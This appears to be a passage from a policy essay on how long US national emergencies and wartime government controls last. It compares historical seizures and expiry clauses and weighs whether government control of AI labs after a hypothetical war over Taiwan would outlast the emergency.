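The evidence for a ratchet is stronger in emergency law. In 1973 a Senate committee found four old national emergencies still in force, as Little recounts. One was President Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, and another was President Truman's Korean War emergency, which had outlasted the armistice by 20 years. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four. Under the act, the president must announce a new emergency publicly, and it lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

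The act doesn't define an emergency. A declaration can unlock about 150 legal powers, according to a Brennan Center count cited in WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*.

Presidents now routinely renew national emergencies. There were 48 in force in early 2026 (The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*) and about 50 by late 2026. Most of them support economic sanctions. One of the newest, which President Trump declared in August, concerns the electricity grid (White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The oldest dates from November 14, 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. Trump renewed it on November 3, 2026, when the United States had been at war with Iran for eight months. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) says that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still implementing agreements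 from January 1981, but it does not mention the war.

Not every emergency lasts, though. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 34 declarations up to the end of 2001, of which 10 were still in force in mid-2026. Some of the other 24, including those over South Africa and Panama, ended when their cause did, and presidents replaced several with newer emergencies on the same subject. In 2014, President Obama ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 emergency over Iraq but left the emergency itself in place, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026.

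Two emergencies on the list are directly connected to AI. President George W. Bush's declaration of August 2001 kept export controls in force until Congress passed the permanent law that the Commerce Department later used against Anthropic. In August 2023 President Biden declared another emergency to restrict American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI, and Trump has since renewed it.

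#### Why Congress seldom stops one

Under the 1976 act, a majority of both houses could end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional (Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto. If every member votes, overriding the veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency over the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution. Congress was able to end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 because President Biden signed the resolution.

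Courts are a weak check on how long an emergency lasts. They often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question, though they will rule on how a president uses emergency powers. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, but a month later he renewed the emergency over trade deficits that had been one basis for them.

For decades presidents showed some restraint in declaring emergencies. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only five declarations before 2019 outside the sanctions law, all after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Diamond finds that in the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many emergency orders of this kind as any predecessor had in a whole presidency. His energy emergency made it possible to waive limits on the Defense Production Act's spending powers. The waiver's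 only legal condition is that an emergency exists, so a president could finance chip plants the same way.

### The seven cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Form of control | Legal basis | End date | Returned | Remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | First World War | Navy ran the stations | Radio Act of 1912 | March 1, 1920 | Stations the Navy had not bought | Navy's purchases; emergency power over radio |
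| OSRD | Second World War | Research contracts; patent secrecy | Executive order; 1940 secrecy law | 1945 for most secrecy orders; 1947 for the agency | Scientists; most secret inventions | Federal research funding; a new secrecy law |
| Korean War | North Korea's invasion | Rationing, price controls, steel seizure | Defense Production Act; none for the seizure | June 1952 for steel; mid-1953 for most controls | Steel mills; freedom to set prices | Priority ratings; production subsidies |
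| Chip shortage | Pandemic demand and full fabs | Voluntary survey, with a threat of compulsion | Defense Production Act, threatened only | Shortage eased in 2022–23 | Nothing to return | Chip subsidies; EU crisis powers |
| Nexperia | Reports of assets moving abroad | Veto over major decisions | Dutch emergency law of 1952 | Suspended November 19, 2025 | Freedom from the veto | Court's measures; a divided company |
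| Russia and Ukraine | Russia's 2022 invasion | Ukrainian seizures; compulsory Russian contracts | Martial law; Russian law of July 2022 | None yet | Nothing so far | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic | Contract dispute; flaw in a model's safeguards | Supply-chain designation; license to serve foreigners | Procurement law; export controls | June 30, 2026 for the license; none for one designation | Access to both models | Security commitments; exclusion from defense work |

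Four different things can outlast an emergency: possession of a firm or its property, legal power, institutions, and habits of dependence.

Government possession of private businesses has usually ended, at least in the United States. Within 16 months of the 1918 armistice, the government returned the railroads, the telephone lines and the radio stations it had taken over without buying. It kept the radio stations it had bought, because their former owners had no claim to them. It lost control of the steel mills after 55 days. These are only a few cases, from a country whose wars ended with its economy and courts intact. Ukraine still holds the five companies it took over, but it is still at war.

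The atomic bomb program is the clearest exception. The government had built and owned the plants, and in 1946 Congress gave a new civilian agency a near-monopoly on the technology. Private companies could not own reactors until 1954. Secrecy and the rivalry with the Soviet Union made giving up control look dangerous, and no previous private owner could demand the plants back.

The US government has kept its wartime legal powers longer than it has kept the property it seized. The president's emergency authority over radio is over a century old, and agencies still use the Korean War's priority ratings every day. Congress was quicker to drop powers that voters felt directly, but few voters would feel an order to a handful of cloud companies unless their own services got worse.

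The record on institutions is more mixed. The OSRD and the Korean War agencies closed, but other agencies took over some of their work. The chip shortage left the United States with a subsidy program and Europe with a crisis procedure, though neither government had seized anything.

Habits of dependence are the hardest to put dates on. Universities came to rely on federal research money after 1945, and the Pentagon came to rely on rated orders. Dependence can also shrink after a government intervenes, as it did when the two halves of Nexperia found other suppliers.

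Governments usually give back the companies they take over in wartime, while legal powers and dependence remain. But what remains seems to have little to do with whether the government temporarily held a company. The Office of Scientific Research and Development took over no companies, yet it changed American science for decades. The main legacy of the 1952 steel seizure was a court ruling against the president.

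### Would control of AI last longer?

Several conditions after a war over Taiwan would resemble those that kept the atomic program in government hands. A ceasefire might leave China and the United States rearming, each afraid that the other was training a better model. It might also be unclear whether the war was over, so a control meant to last "until the end of the war" could last a long time. In the Iran war, for example, the Senate rejected a resolution to limit the war by 51 votes to 48 in November 2026 (The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers*, 2026), and the American blockade was still in force at the end of the month (PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade*, 2026).

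Secrecy would keep some of the people who usually demand an end to wartime controls from knowing enough to object. In 1918 Marconi and the amateur radio operators knew what the Navy had taken and complained to Congress. Few outsiders would know what a classified AI project was doing or whether it was still necessary.

The armed forces would also have built their planning and cyber operations around particular models. Even during its dispute with Anthropic, the government allowed six months to phase Claude out.

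The most practical reason to delay lifting controls would be a chip shortage. If the fighting destroyed Taiwan's fabs, officials could defend rationing for years after a ceasefire by citing the shortage instead of the war.

The strongest reason for a government to release the AI labs is the cost of funding them. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that big technology companies are spending an amount on compute clusters this year equal to more than three-quarters of the US defense budget for fiscal 2024. A government that kept the labs would have to find similar sums every year, or their models would fall behind. Private investors would be unlikely to fund companies they did not control. These investors are also a much larger group than radio's shareholders were in 1919, particularly since Anthropic sold shares to the public.

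Courts and elections would help less predictably. A court might take months to rule, as in the tariff case, and a new Congress might be more afraid of China than the old one. Open-weight models could make some controls pointless. If an open model matched a restricted one within a year, officials would gain little by continuing to limit access to the restricted one, though they might control chips instead.

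A seized data center would probably go back to its owner within a year or two of a ceasefire, while rationing might last as long as the shortage. The legal powers and the military's reliance on the labs would probably outlast both. A single probability that control "outlasts the emergency", like the 0.40 in the opening example, does not show these differences.

The government could also return a model's weights and keep a copy, which it could not do with a radio station. The copy would soon be out of date, but what officials had learned about the lab's methods might stay useful for years, and no court could take that knowledge away from them.

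### Expiry clauses and other safeguards

The usual safeguard is a date on which a power lapses, and its effect depends largely on who must act to prevent that.

| What the law requires | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The president renews it | National emergencies | 10 of the 34 declared by 2001 still in force |
| Congress renews it | Defense Production Act | At least 53 renewals and some lapses; four of seven titles gone |
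| Congress renews it | Three surveillance powers, most from the Patriot Act of 2001 | Lapsed in March 2020 |
| It ends a set time after the war | Railroad law of 1918 | Railroads returned on March 1, 1920 |
| Congress repeals it | Plant seizure under the Selective Service Act | Still law after 78 years |

The railroad law limited federal control to 21 months after the peace treaty took effect. William McAdoo, who ran the railroads, therefore needed Congress to vote for the five extra years he wanted, and it could refuse by doing nothing. Under the National Emergencies Act, a president can renew an emergency each year unless Congress votes to end it.

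The law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver propose limiting emergency powers through short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by judges (EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers*, 2026). The abstract of their chapter on the subject describes many of these powers as "near-blank checks" (Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). Diamond also wants legislation but expects Trump to veto it, and so asks judges to examine the facts behind an emergency more skeptically in the meantime.

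A congressional vote in the first weeks of a war would be a weak check. Congress passed the Patriot Act by overwhelming majorities soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*. Later votes are a stronger check, because by then members know how officials have used the power and the affected firms have had time to organize.

Laws can also expire at a bad time, as the Defense Production Act did before the Gulf War. Officials relied on older laws instead, which suggests that a time limit on one statute may only lead them to use another. The June proposal would end civilian rationing under the act after 18 months at most, but it would not affect the export controls that took Fable 5 offline, which have no expiry date.
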